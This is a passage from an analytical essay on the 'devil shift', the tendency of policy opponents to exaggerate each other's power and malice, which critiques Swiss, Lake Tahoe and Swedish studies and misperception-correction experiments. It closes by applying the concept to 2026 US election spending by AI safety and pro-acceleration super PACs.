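| Venue shopping, from 0 to 1 | +0.94 (significant) | +0.74 |
| Socioeconomic conflict | +0.10 (significant) | +0.16 (significant) |

These estimates show that power was exaggerated after all, but only for some organisations in some processes. For a party with the Radical Democrats' reputation in the pension reform, the estimated power score is about 0.14, close to the 0.13 the Radical Democrats actually received. For a federal office in the process on free movement, it is about −0.12. Averaging two such scores gives a number near zero.

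Fischer and colleagues assign each devil shift score to the organisation being judged, not to the opponents judging it. A high average for parties therefore means that other organisations misjudge parties, and it doesn't show whether parties misjudge anyone. When Fischer and colleagues write that parties and interest groups "suffer" more from the devil shift or are more "affected" by it, this can sound as if parties are worse judges of their opponents than federal offices are.

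This matters because several of the reasons for expecting the result concern the people who judge. The researchers suggest, for example, that parties and interest groups may want to exaggerate their opponents' power to rally their members. If so, parties should give distorted answers about others, which the regression doesn't test. Parties could get high scores because they attack their opponents in public, even if every party judged everyone else accurately.

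The researchers could have reversed the calculation by averaging the errors each representative made about all his opponents, then checking whether party officials made larger errors than civil servants. Their interviews contain the answers needed for this.

The same confusion affects their practical advice. They recommend government bodies as mediators because the devil shift affects them less, and Jordi quotes Fischer's opinion that such bodies can be "neutral and credible". The results give some support to "credible", since opponents have a more accurate idea of where a federal office stands. But an office that everyone judges correctly may still misjudge the parties it is trying to bring together, so the results don't support "neutral".

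Opponents exaggerated their differences with powerful organisations more than with weak ones. The researchers attribute this to powerful organisations standing out within their coalition and so attracting most of the criticism. But the reason may be that people know more about what powerful organisations want. A representative who had never thought about a small professional association might not have marked it as an opponent, and if the researchers counted that as seeing no difference, the association's malice score would be low. Its opponents would then seem to judge it more fairly than they judged the Radical Democrats.

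### Venue shopping or just taking part

The largest number in the regression table is for the link between venue shopping and exaggerating opponents' power, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Venue shopping means moving a dispute to wherever one expects to do best. A group that fails to persuade a ministry might go to court or collect signatures for a referendum. The researchers expected this to make conflict worse, because groups that shop for venues often treat their opponents as enemies and don't have to get on with them.

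However, they measured how many parties and interest groups took part in the expert committees, consultations and other stages before a bill reached parliament. On average, 28 per cent took part in each stage of the nuclear energy process and 48 per cent in each stage of the road and rail fund process. In the regression, a difference of this size is associated with power scores about 0.19 higher, which is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest process averages.

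A trade union that sits on three expert committees may not have moved the dispute to another venue. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the figure does not reveal each actor's pattern of venue shopping, but they consider it an acceptable substitute. Fischer had earlier used almost the same figure as part of a measure of how open a process was, and he argued that openness gives actors a chance to meet, exchange views and agree on a solution. If the figure is read as a sign of openness, opponents overrated each other's power more where more of them took part in the preparatory work, which is nearly the opposite of the explanation in the later article.

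The result is also fragile. The effects of venue shopping and type of conflict on power each disappeared when the researchers left the other variable out of the regression. They attribute most of this to the road and rail fund, which had the widest participation but was not a dispute between Left and Right. With only nine processes, one unusual process can change the results considerably, and the researchers warn that such a small number makes false positives more likely. Under an alternative statistical method, venue shopping also had a significant effect on malice, but they preferred the more cautious estimates, in which it did not.

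### What the power measure could have missed

The baseline for power includes the opponents' own answers, as in the example of the mining company. Fischer and colleagues don't correct for this, but the correction below needs only simple arithmetic.

Let *O* be the share of an organisation's opponents who call it very influential, *R* the share of everyone else who do, and *w* the opponents' share of all the people asked. The baseline is then *wO* + (1 − *w*)*R*, and the score is

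*O* − [*wO* + (1 − *w*)*R*] = (1 − *w*)(*O* − *R*)

The score is therefore only 1 − *w* times the gap between opponents and everyone else. If opponents made up a third of the people asked about the pension reform, the Radical Democrats' score of 0.13 would be two-thirds of a true gap of 0.195. Given the sizes of the coalitions, the party had between 4 and 11 opponents among the 23 organisations, so the gap was between about 0.16 and 0.25.

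This problem makes errors look smaller, but it can't turn an underestimate of an organisation's power into an overestimate. It affects small coalitions more, because most coalition members are their opponents. In the process on free movement, the two-member coalition faced 19 opponents among 26 organisations, so a score for either member would show only about 27 per cent of the gap. If a large majority greatly exaggerated the power of a small minority, this would be difficult to detect in the Swiss study.

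The scores also have a ceiling. Every representative of the Left called the Radical Democrats very influential, which was the highest possible answer. With a baseline of 0.87, the largest possible score was 0.13. Someone on the Left who thought the party was influential would have given the same answer as someone who thought it secretly controlled the country. This may partly explain why powerful organisations did not get higher power scores than weak ones.

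A further problem is that people systematically attributed more power to organisations they worked with. Two members of the team found this in *Unpacking reputational power* (Fischer and Sciarini, 2015), which examined why people in ten Swiss processes considered others powerful. They still found the method reassuring overall. But the bias inflates the baseline, so opponents who judge an organisation's power accurately can appear to underestimate it.

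Suppose 24 people rate a business association, of whom eight are its opponents, eight are its partners and eight have no dealings with it. If everyone judged it fairly, four people in each group would call it very influential. Four opponents and four outsiders call it that, but so do six partners. The baseline is therefore 14/24, or 0.58, while the opponents' figure is 0.50. The association scores −0.08 even though its opponents judged it fairly. Several of the negative averages in Switzerland are about this size.

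If six of the eight opponents had also named it, they would have been exaggerating by 25 percentage points. But the baseline would have risen to 16/24, so the score would have been only 0.08, the same as the highest process average in the study.

The Swiss results still make it unlikely that opponents generally rated an actor's power much higher than its allies did, because a large gap would have produced clearly positive averages. But opponents and allies could both have exaggerated the actor's power by about the same amount.

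### Why the malice scores are probably too high

The malice measure has a more serious flaw, which Fischer and colleagues do not discuss. It compares a yes-or-no answer with a graded distance. Suppose a law raises a single issue, and an employers' association gives the solution a 1 while a trade union gives it a 3. They differ by 2 points out of a possible 3, so their real difference is 0.67. The union's representative correctly says that the two wanted different things. His answer counts as 1, so he appears to have exaggerated the difference by 0.33.

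He could not have answered more accurately, because saying that the two wanted similar things would have been wrong by 0.67 in the other direction. In a random group of organisations, mistakes in the two directions might partly cancel out, since people who correctly report a small disagreement as agreement get negative scores. But the researchers had used the same answers to decide who counted as an opponent. Two organisations were likely to end up in opposing coalitions because they had said that they disagreed, so nearly all the answers about opponents were bound to be 1.

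In the pension reform, for example, the Left's average answer about the Radical Democrats was 0.89 and the measured difference was 0.45. The party would have scored zero if only 45 per cent of the Left's representatives had said that they disagreed with it. But if the other 55 per cent had seen no disagreement, the computer program might well not have put the party and the Left in opposing groups. If all of the representatives had correctly reported a disagreement, the party would have scored 0.55, which is higher than the 0.44 it received. The party could therefore have received its score even if nobody on the Left had misjudged it.

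The graded distance may also be too small, because two actors can be equally satisfied with a law but want different things from it. The telecommunications law opened part of the former monopoly's network to competitors. Fischer describes the result as a typical compromise that fully satisfied nobody. A competitor who thought the law did too little and a trade unionist who thought it did too much could both have answered "rather unsatisfied", and the researchers would have recorded no difference between them. If each had then said that they wanted different things, both would have received the largest possible exaggeration score, even though they were right.

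The researchers could have avoided most of this by asking each representative to guess how satisfied his opponents were with each issue. The guess and the opponents' own answer would then have been on the same scale, and a representative who guessed correctly every time would have scored zero.

The comparisons between processes deserve more trust than the averages themselves, because a constant error in the measure cannot by itself explain why the scores differ. If the yes-or-no question added 0.2 to every average, subtracting it would still leave the spending cuts 0.31 above the law on foreigners, and the five socioeconomic processes would still have the five highest malice scores.

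But the error can vary, because it depends on how far apart the opponents really are. When everyone correctly reports a disagreement, opponents whose real difference is 0.9 get a malice score of 0.1, while those whose real difference is 0.6 get 0.4. These scores are almost the same as the lowest and highest averages in the study. So a process could have a high malice score because its opponents were relatively close together, even if nobody had made a mistake.

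Opponents should differ little in how satisfied they are when a law is a compromise that leaves everyone a bit unhappy. That fits the telecommunications law but fits the spending cuts badly. According to Fischer, a conservative coalition with about three-quarters of the power pushed the cuts through, so its opponents were presumably much less satisfied than it was, yet this process had the highest malice score. The researchers explain this by saying that the Left and the Right have fought over money for so long that they no longer notice where they agree, and they may well be right.

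## Whether contact or correction reduces it

The Swiss researchers interviewed each representative once, so they could not tell whether opponents came to judge each other more accurately over time. Other researchers have gone back to the same dispute after several years, or run experiments in which they told people what the other side really thought, but their results conflict.

### Lake Tahoe after the settlement

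When Sabatier and colleagues surveyed people at Lake Tahoe in 1984, the conflict was still bitter. In 1987 the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (TRPA) adopted a plan the two sides had negotiated. Weible, Siddiki and Pierce (2011) compared the 1984 survey with later ones from 1990 and the early 2000s, and found that fewer people showed a devil shift after the plan.

Both sides had a reason to settle. TRPA's *2023 Threshold Evaluation Executive Summary* reports that builders filled in wetlands for housing, hotels and businesses, and that in the 1960s the depth to which people could see into the lake shrank by 1.2 feet a year. Tourists come for the clear water, so a cloudy lake threatened hotel owners as well as conservationists.

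The two sides also came to agree on more. In *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change* (2009), Weible and Sabatier compared questionnaires from 1984 and 2001 and found that the coalitions' beliefs about water quality had converged on some points. In *No sparks fly* (2005), Weible, Sabatier and Nechodom found that people of every affiliation worried about forest fires, supported thinning the trees and doubted that thinning would spoil the view. They may have agreed about fire all along, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But people under a devil shift might never discover that they agree.

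Convergence between the two sides' positions makes the hopeful result harder to interpret. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (no building) to 10 (no restrictions), a preservationist stayed at 1 throughout. In 1984 a developer stood at 8, and she thought he stood at 10. By 2001 he had moved to 5, and she thought he stood at 7. The gap she saw had shrunk from 9 points to 6, so she probably thought better of him. Her opinion improved because he had moved, and she still exaggerated his position by 2 points, as she did in 1984.

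Over so long a period, many of the people involved will also have retired or moved away. If a younger colleague who had never sued anybody replaced a preservationist who had spent the 1970s in court, the survey results would improve even though neither had learned anything about developers. Weible and colleagues also had no lake without a settlement to compare with Tahoe. Hostility may have begun to fade before 1987, which would help explain why the two sides could negotiate a plan.

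If the settlement reduced the devil shift, it probably did so slowly. A decade after the plan, High Country News (1997) described a "fragile peace" that was only beginning to spread around the lake. The article was about a man who died in a shooting and had apparently meant to go on to kill members of the regional planning board over a grudge.

### Trust in watershed partnerships

In *To Trust an Adversary* (2005), Leach and Sabatier studied how trust arises among people who negotiated face to face for years in partnerships that managed local rivers and their surroundings by consensus. A companion chapter, *Are trust and social capital the keys to success?* (2005), covers 76 such partnerships in California and Washington.

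People trusted each other more where there was no devil shift, but Leach and Sabatier define the devil shift as the belief that one's opponents have more power than one's allies, without comparing that belief to each side's actual power. Suppose an irrigators' association really has a power of 7 out of 10 and an environmental group has a power of 4. An environmentalist who gives those ratings shows a devil shift under this definition, although her ratings are correct. An irrigator who rates the environmental group at 6 and his own side at 7 does not, although he has overrated his opponents by 2 points.

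The result therefore has an explanation that involves no bias. People have less to fear from opponents who can't overpower them, so it makes sense to trust weaker opponents more. Leach and Sabatier also found more trust where politics had reached a stalemate, which fits this explanation because neither side in a stalemate can impose what it wants.

They also found that trust depended more on whether people thought the negotiations were fair and legitimate than on how many agreements the partnership had produced. Trust was also higher in small, stable groups and in groups with clear decision-making rules. So how a venue is run may matter more than the fact that opponents meet there.

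### Eight years of Swedish committees

Since 2009 each of Sweden's 21 regions has had a committee of 14 to 16 members that deals with hunting arrangements and compensation for damage. It also helps to set minimum levels for the region's bears, wolverines, lynx, wolves and golden eagles. The county governor chairs the committee, and the other seats go to politicians and representatives of interests such as hunting, nature conservation, farming, forestry and, in some regions, reindeer herding.

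Nilsson and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all of the roughly 305 ordinary members in 2013 and another in 2017. The response rates were 62 and 71 per cent. Swedish regulations group the regions into three management areas, and the researchers treated each as a separate policy subsystem. They defined the hunting coalition as the members who represented hunting, plus those who both shared the hunters' views and worked with them. They defined the conservation coalition the same way.

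Members marked the interests they considered the most powerful influence on Swedish carnivore policy, and many marked more than one. The table shows the percentage of each coalition that marked conservation and the percentage that marked hunting.

| Area and year | People in hunting and conservation coalitions | Hunting coalition naming conservation | Conservation coalition naming conservation | Conservation coalition naming hunting | Hunting coalition naming hunting |
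|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, 2013 | 21 and 9 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 38.1 |
| North, 2017 | 21 and 6 | 76.2 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 28.6 |
| Central, 2013 | 27 and 13 | 74.1 | 38.5 | 84.6 | 25.9 |
| Central, 2017 | 33 and 18 | 51.5 | 11.1 | 77.8 | 9.1 |
| South, 2013 | 34 and 8 | 73.5 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| South, 2017 | 38 and 14 | 68.4 | 21.4 | 92.9 | 18.4 |

In the north in 2013, 18 of the 21 people in the hunting coalition called the conservation coalition powerful, while none of the nine people in the conservation coalition did. In every area and both years, each coalition was much more likely to call its opponents powerful than the opponents were to call themselves powerful, and all of these differences were statistically significant.

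Between 2013 and 2017, none of the coalitions significantly changed its view of its opponents' power. The disagreement between the coalitions did not shrink either. Their answers to questions about conservation and hunting differed by an average of about 60 percentage points across the areas in both years.

The largest change in how a coalition saw its opponents came in the central area, where the share of the hunting coalition that named conservation fell from 74 to 52 per cent. The share of the conservation coalition that named its own side fell even further, from 38 to 11 per cent. Because both fell together, the most likely explanation is that conservation had actually lost influence or that another interest had come to seem more important, rather than that the hunting coalition had begun to judge its opponents more accurately.

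Both coalitions came to see government agencies as much more powerful. In 2013 no more than 11 per cent of any coalition named them as one of the most powerful influences, but by 2017 between 50 and 88 per cent did. Nilsson and colleagues link this to how centralised the policy is, but it was already centralised in 2013. Members were able to revise their opinions about power, but not in a way that brought the coalitions closer together.

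### How much the Swedish result can bear

Some of the coalitions were too small for a statistical test to detect a change. Nilsson and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the same people's answers at two times and counts only those who changed their answer. In the exact version of the test, at least six people have to change, all in the same direction, for a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. The northern conservation coalition had nine people in 2013 and six in 2017. Even if all six had been in it in 2013, every one of them would have had to change their answer. The northern answers changed so little that the researchers could not run the test on them.

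The average gap of 60 points is better evidence than the tests because it doesn't depend on any one small group. If the committees had been steadily correcting people's mistakes, the gap would probably have narrowed at least a little.

But the first survey came four years after the committees began work. If meeting opponents corrects the worst mistakes quickly, the improvement would have happened before anyone measured it. The gap in 2013 might have been 60 points because it had already fallen from 80. The study shows only that the next four years made no visible difference.

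The study also had no baseline. Nilsson and colleagues treat the disagreement between the coalitions as the devil shift, but, as in European trade policy, disagreement alone doesn't show which side is wrong. About 40 per cent of respondents belonged to neither coalition, and their opinions could have served as a rough baseline, like the one Fischer and colleagues used in Switzerland.

The questionnaire could also have missed what members learned from each other. It asked about policy in Sweden as a whole, but members met on regional committees whose plans had to fit national ones. A hunter might discover that a conservationist on his committee has little influence in their region and still believe, perhaps correctly, that conservation organisations have a lot of influence on national policy. His answer would then stay the same despite what he had learned.

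The study's result on beliefs and identity is weaker than the one on contact. Beliefs came out ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, but if each comparison were a coin toss, they would do at least that well 39 per cent of the time. The two ways of sorting people into coalitions were also highly correlated (0.77), so the comparisons were often between nearly the same groups of people.

### Why Lake Tahoe and Sweden might differ

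The coalitions at Lake Tahoe settled their main dispute, which the Swedish committees could not do. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency made the final decisions on how many carnivores each region should have, and earlier research found that committee members had less influence than they had expected when they joined. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that this limited mandate left members with little chance to learn from each other. Hunters and conservationists who can't decide how many wolves there should be can't find out whether the other side would keep an agreement about it.

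Common goals may matter too. According to the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954, contact between groups improves relations when members meet as equals and work towards a common goal. Developers and preservationists at Tahoe both wanted clear water. In Sweden, a farmer who has lost sheep to wolves and a conservationist who wants more wolves sit on the committee as equals, but they don't share such a goal.

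The Tahoe surveys also covered a much longer period. If the peace there was still fragile after ten years, a large change in Sweden after four would be surprising, and Nilsson and colleagues give the short interval as one possible reason for their result. They also think the committees may have spent their time on business other than building trust, or that members' beliefs may have been too deeply rooted for meetings to affect. But they cite earlier studies that found small changes in members' policy core beliefs and some signs of learning, which is evidence against this last explanation.

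The two studies also surveyed different kinds of people. Each Swedish committee member represented the organisation that had nominated them. A hunter in that position may feel he would let his association down by telling a researcher that hunters had the upper hand. The Tahoe surveys went to people involved in the lake's policy generally, including some who had probably never taken part in the negotiations. If those people's opinions also improved, the settlement itself must have caused some of the improvement, because they had not had the contact.

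Another possibility is that the results don't conflict. The clearest finding at Lake Tahoe in 1984 was about opponents' motives and conduct, which the Swedish questionnaire didn't cover. People who serve on a committee together for years could come to think each other honest and still disagree about who is winning. The Swedish study suggests that contact doesn't correct exaggerated views of opponents' power, but it offers almost no evidence about exaggerated views of their malice. The case for contact is stronger for malice, because a conversation can reveal more about a person's reasons than about their political influence.

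### Telling people what their opponents think

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers decide at random who receives a correction. Most deal with metaperceptions, which are beliefs about what other people think. For example, a researcher asks Democrats how many Republicans support political violence, tells half of the Democrats the true figure from a survey, and then compares the two halves.

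In some studies, correction helped. Lees and Cikara found that people judged the other group less harshly after learning that they had misjudged its opinions, and Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) found much the same when they repeated the work in 26 countries. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies with a total of 4,741 people. Democrats and Republicans greatly exaggerated the other side's support for violence, which made them more willing to support it themselves. Correcting the mistake reduced their support.

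Corrections have also worked in a much bloodier conflict. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reports that, in research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the great majority of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group thought the other opposed it much less. Jewish and Arab citizens who learned the other group's actual views became more opposed to violence.

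In the Niskanen Center interview *How to reduce partisan animosity*, a researcher from a large trial of 25 short interventions said that correcting misperceptions was the most effective way to improve Americans' democratic attitudes.

There is also substantial contrary evidence. Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective*, combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections to be weak. They then ran three experiments with 2,846 people. Participants changed their beliefs about the other party after a correction, but this had no consistent effect on how much they disliked that party or on their support for violence or undemocratic practices.

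Their result fits poorly with the bias view of the devil shift, which holds that mistakes about opponents increase hostility. If such mistakes were the only cause, correcting one should reduce the hostility somewhat. Hostility may instead come first, with people making their estimates to match it. A man who dislikes Republicans and has never thought about how many of them support violence will probably give a high number when surveyed, and learning the real number gives him no reason to like them.

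Dias and colleagues also surveyed 9,810 Americans between the autumn of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. A person's estimate of the other party's support for violence or undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next, while hostility stayed fairly stable. Many people seem to have been guessing, which suggests that some of what researchers correct is hardly a belief. This doesn't invalidate the experiments, because random changes tend to average out across a group.

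Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when participants also received competing information. In an experiment, the correction is normally the last thing participants read about the other party before answering, but afterward they go back to the news, where they may find competing information.

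Correcting people's opinions of each other's character has had similarly modest results. The University of Michigan's *Challenging political stereotypes* describes an experiment that gave participants accurate information about how competent and warm members of the two parties were. On average, the gap between participants' feelings for the two parties remained substantial. Before the correction, they wanted about $1 more to chat anonymously for ten minutes with someone from the other party than with someone from their own. That aversion is real but small compared with, for example, that of a rancher who hasn't spoken to the local conservation group since it sued him.

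### Why advocates may be harder to correct

Nearly all of this research is about voters, whereas the devil shift is about people who work on one policy for years. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people infer what a whole party thinks from what some of its members do. Democrats who watched Republicans storm the Capitol, for example, had some reason to suspect that many Republican voters rejected democracy. The inference goes wrong because it generalizes from a few very visible people to tens of millions of others, and survey data can correct it.

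An advocate seldom makes that mistake, because she faces perhaps 20 opposing organisations and knows the people who run them. She wants to know whether a particular developer will keep his word, and she can't learn that from an average of developers' views. She may also doubt the survey, since a developer who expects to bargain with her has a reason to misstate his aims to researchers.

*Partisan Animosity as Blame* argues that corrections of this kind work by changing how people judge their opponents' character. People overestimate how many of their opponents hold objectionable beliefs, conclude that the other side is violent or callous, and become hostile. Advocates may instead reach the same conclusion from a broken promise or a lawsuit, and learning how many people in the other coalition actually hold those beliefs would not change that evidence.

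Advocates also constantly encounter competing information. A wolf advocate may learn that most hunters accept some protection for wolves, then be reminded by an ally of the hunter who shot one illegally. Druckman's result suggests that the correction would then do little. If she runs an organisation whose members give money because they fear the hunters, accepting the correction could also cost her donations, whereas a voter can think better of the other party without losing anything.

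Advocates know their subject well enough to understand a detailed correction, and they have a practical use for an accurate one because they may soon have to negotiate. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices*, by Druckman, Kang and colleagues, offers some evidence that people who work in politics can be corrected. Legislators are closer to advocates than voters are, because they deal with their opponents at work and have supporters to satisfy. But the study measured support for undemocratic practices, and most coalitions in a dispute over wolves or water already accept elections and courts. The difficulty is getting them to accept a compromise.

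These corrections also concern what opponents think and are prepared to do, so they address perceived malice rather than perceived power. A Democrat who learns that few Republicans support violence has no reason to change her estimate of how many seats they will win. To correct an exaggerated view of power, a researcher would first need a measure of actual power reliable enough to be sure that the advocates were wrong.

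The Swedish committees would be a good place to try both. Researchers could ask every member to guess what the other coalition wants and how often it has got its way, show a random half of them the real answers, and survey everyone again after a year. All the members would keep meeting as before, so any difference between the two halves would come from the correction, not the contact.

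## How AI safety and pro-acceleration groups describe each other

The American dispute over artificial intelligence is much newer than the one over Lake Tahoe, but it already has two organised coalitions that spend heavily on elections and speak badly of each other. Members of the AI safety coalition want binding limits on advanced AI or slower development because they fear severe harm. Those in the pro-acceleration coalition oppose such limits because they expect slower development to do more harm.

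### The two coalitions and the actors who fit neither

The main campaign organisation on the pro-acceleration side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

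Its rival is Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created it to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It too has a super PAC for each party, along with a nonprofit called Public First Action. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the nonprofit's $80 million to Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot.

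The pro-acceleration case starts from the benefits of technology. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) presents technology as a source of growth and abundance that improves people's lives. On this view, delay is dangerous because it deprives people of whatever medicine and wealth faster development would have brought. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry also argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China.

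The safety case starts from how little anyone understands AI systems. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) points to signs of "situational awareness", meaning that a system seems to register facts about its own circumstances. He sees these signs as a symptom of something complicated inside the system that people can't fully explain or predict, which he calls "inherently very scary". Safety advocates argue that if even the developers can't predict what a system will do, the law should require precautions.

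Anthropic fits neither coalition neatly, because it builds some of the most advanced models and also asks for regulation. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company applauds the Trump administration for speeding up permits for data centres and power supply, but also asks for strict export controls and rules that make developers disclose more. Since it wants data centres built sooner, it is not simply trying to slow AI down, and is better described as an ally of the safety coalition on some laws than as a typical member.

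Some people reject the choice between the two sides. *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argues that this does not require drastic policy interventions. Many voters who oppose data centres are worried about jobs or their neighbourhood, and may never have thought about whether AI could escape human control. They can still vote for the same candidates as people who worry mainly about losing that control.

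The two campaign networks also agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In the March 2026 Illinois primaries, super PACs from both networks opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). The networks disagree mainly over whether a national law should override state laws.

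### Charges against the safety side

Andreessen made some of the best-known accusations in his October 2023 essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes him as writing that his enemies were "not bad people—but rather bad ideas". But he also called impeding AI "a form of murder", which would follow if AI could have saved people who die without it. He claimed that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that included existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics. Because a campaign requires people to run it, his assurance that his enemies were not bad people is hard to take entirely at face value.

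Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called this "a literal enemies list". It cited the fraud trial of the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, then under way, as an example of what happens when people ignore ethics and risk management for the sake of growth. So each side could accuse the other of causing terrible harm before either had an election network.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made a more specific accusation on 14 October 2025, the day after Clark's essay appeared. He replied to Clark on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators, but Sacks seems to have meant that Anthropic was frightening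 legislators into passing rules that would hurt its smaller rivals.

That is a claim about motives. Sacks also made a claim about power when he said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. The two claims are easy to confuse because calling a plot sophisticated can suggest that it succeeded.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer defence, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He denied that the company wanted to harm startups and described them as some of its most important customers.

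Leading the Future's spokesmen have been milder. In March 2026, after a candidate it supported won in Illinois, its strategist Josh Vlasto said he looked forward to working with leaders who would put "innovation over doomerism". He was accusing the safety side of excessive gloom, not dishonesty. After the November election, another spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He advised any "failed candidate" who was serious about regulation to work with a broad coalition, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. His remarks suggest that he did not exaggerate his opponents' power.

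### Charges against the pro-acceleration side

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress, was Leading the Future's first target. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety standards for AI. In November 2025 he said his attackers were on a "quest for unbridled control over the American worker", children and the environment, and that they sounded "terrified" of him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had helped a candidate who was far from the lead, so Bores had an obvious reason to emphasize it.

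When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it warned that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" that oppose more regulation (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic made its opponents sound powerful without calling them wicked.

Sacha Haworth has been less restrained. She runs the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies in general, so she is perhaps more an ally of the safety coalition than part of it. In June 2026 she said the industry's super PACs were spending so much "because they want to write the rules in their favor" (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). After the election she said Leading the Future had meant to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

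Carson, by contrast, has tended to play down his opponents' strength. Before the election he told NOTUS that Leading the Future would struggle against public hostility to AI despite its massive funding. Afterwards he celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". As with the "devil diminished" in some of the gun groups' messages, portraying an opponent as beatable suits an organisation that depends on donors.

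Few voters heard any of this from the super PACs. The Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 of their federal and state ads by August 2026, and most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. In Illinois, the ads focused mainly on opposing Donald Trump and supporting liberal policies. The networks' accusations against each other therefore reached people who already followed the dispute, which is more consistent with using villains to rally supporters than to draw in bystanders.

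### What the two networks spent and won

Some of these claims can be compared with the record of the November 2026 midterm elections. The networks counted their money differently, so the table lists their figures separately.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First and allies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money announced | More than $140 million, with affiliates | $80 million, for Public First Action | Axios |
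| Spending on primaries, filings to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million | UA.News |
| Spending on the general election, filings to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million | UA.News |
| Total spending, early November | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First's own count | NDTV Profit |
| Spending on Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him | NDTV Profit |
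| Supported candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

The first row comes from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The figures to 20 October are CNBC's totals from federal filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They cover spending for or against federal candidates, and the safety side's figure includes Public First and other groups. The networks' early November totals are larger partly because of late spending, and they may also include state races and other costs.

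The safety side spent more than Leading the Future on every measure in the table except general election spending. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, at about 85 per cent compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money in safe seats, and candidates who were certain to win didn't need it. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

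Leading the Future's candidates did badly in close races. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans it supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Democrats did very well across the country that night, and most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost. In Florida, for example, a Public First committee had spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat that Leading the Future had supported in the primary.

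Public First had clearer successes with Democrats. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with its help. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Representative Valerie Foushee survived a primary in North Carolina after one of Public First's committees spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. None of these results proves that the money decided the race.

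### Where claims about power go beyond the record

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation looks exaggerated. In the summer before he wrote, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Anthropic opposed the ban, but so did many other organisations, and one company is unlikely to have persuaded nearly every senator. Regulation also had public support. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

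Anthropic did have some influence. It supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, and Amodei says it proposed an early version of one of the law's provisions. Someone who met Anthropic in every debate about state law could easily credit it with everything its allies did, much as organisations in the four-country climate study overrated gatekeepers. Sacks may have made this mistake, but that is only a conjecture, and he had plenty of other sources of information.

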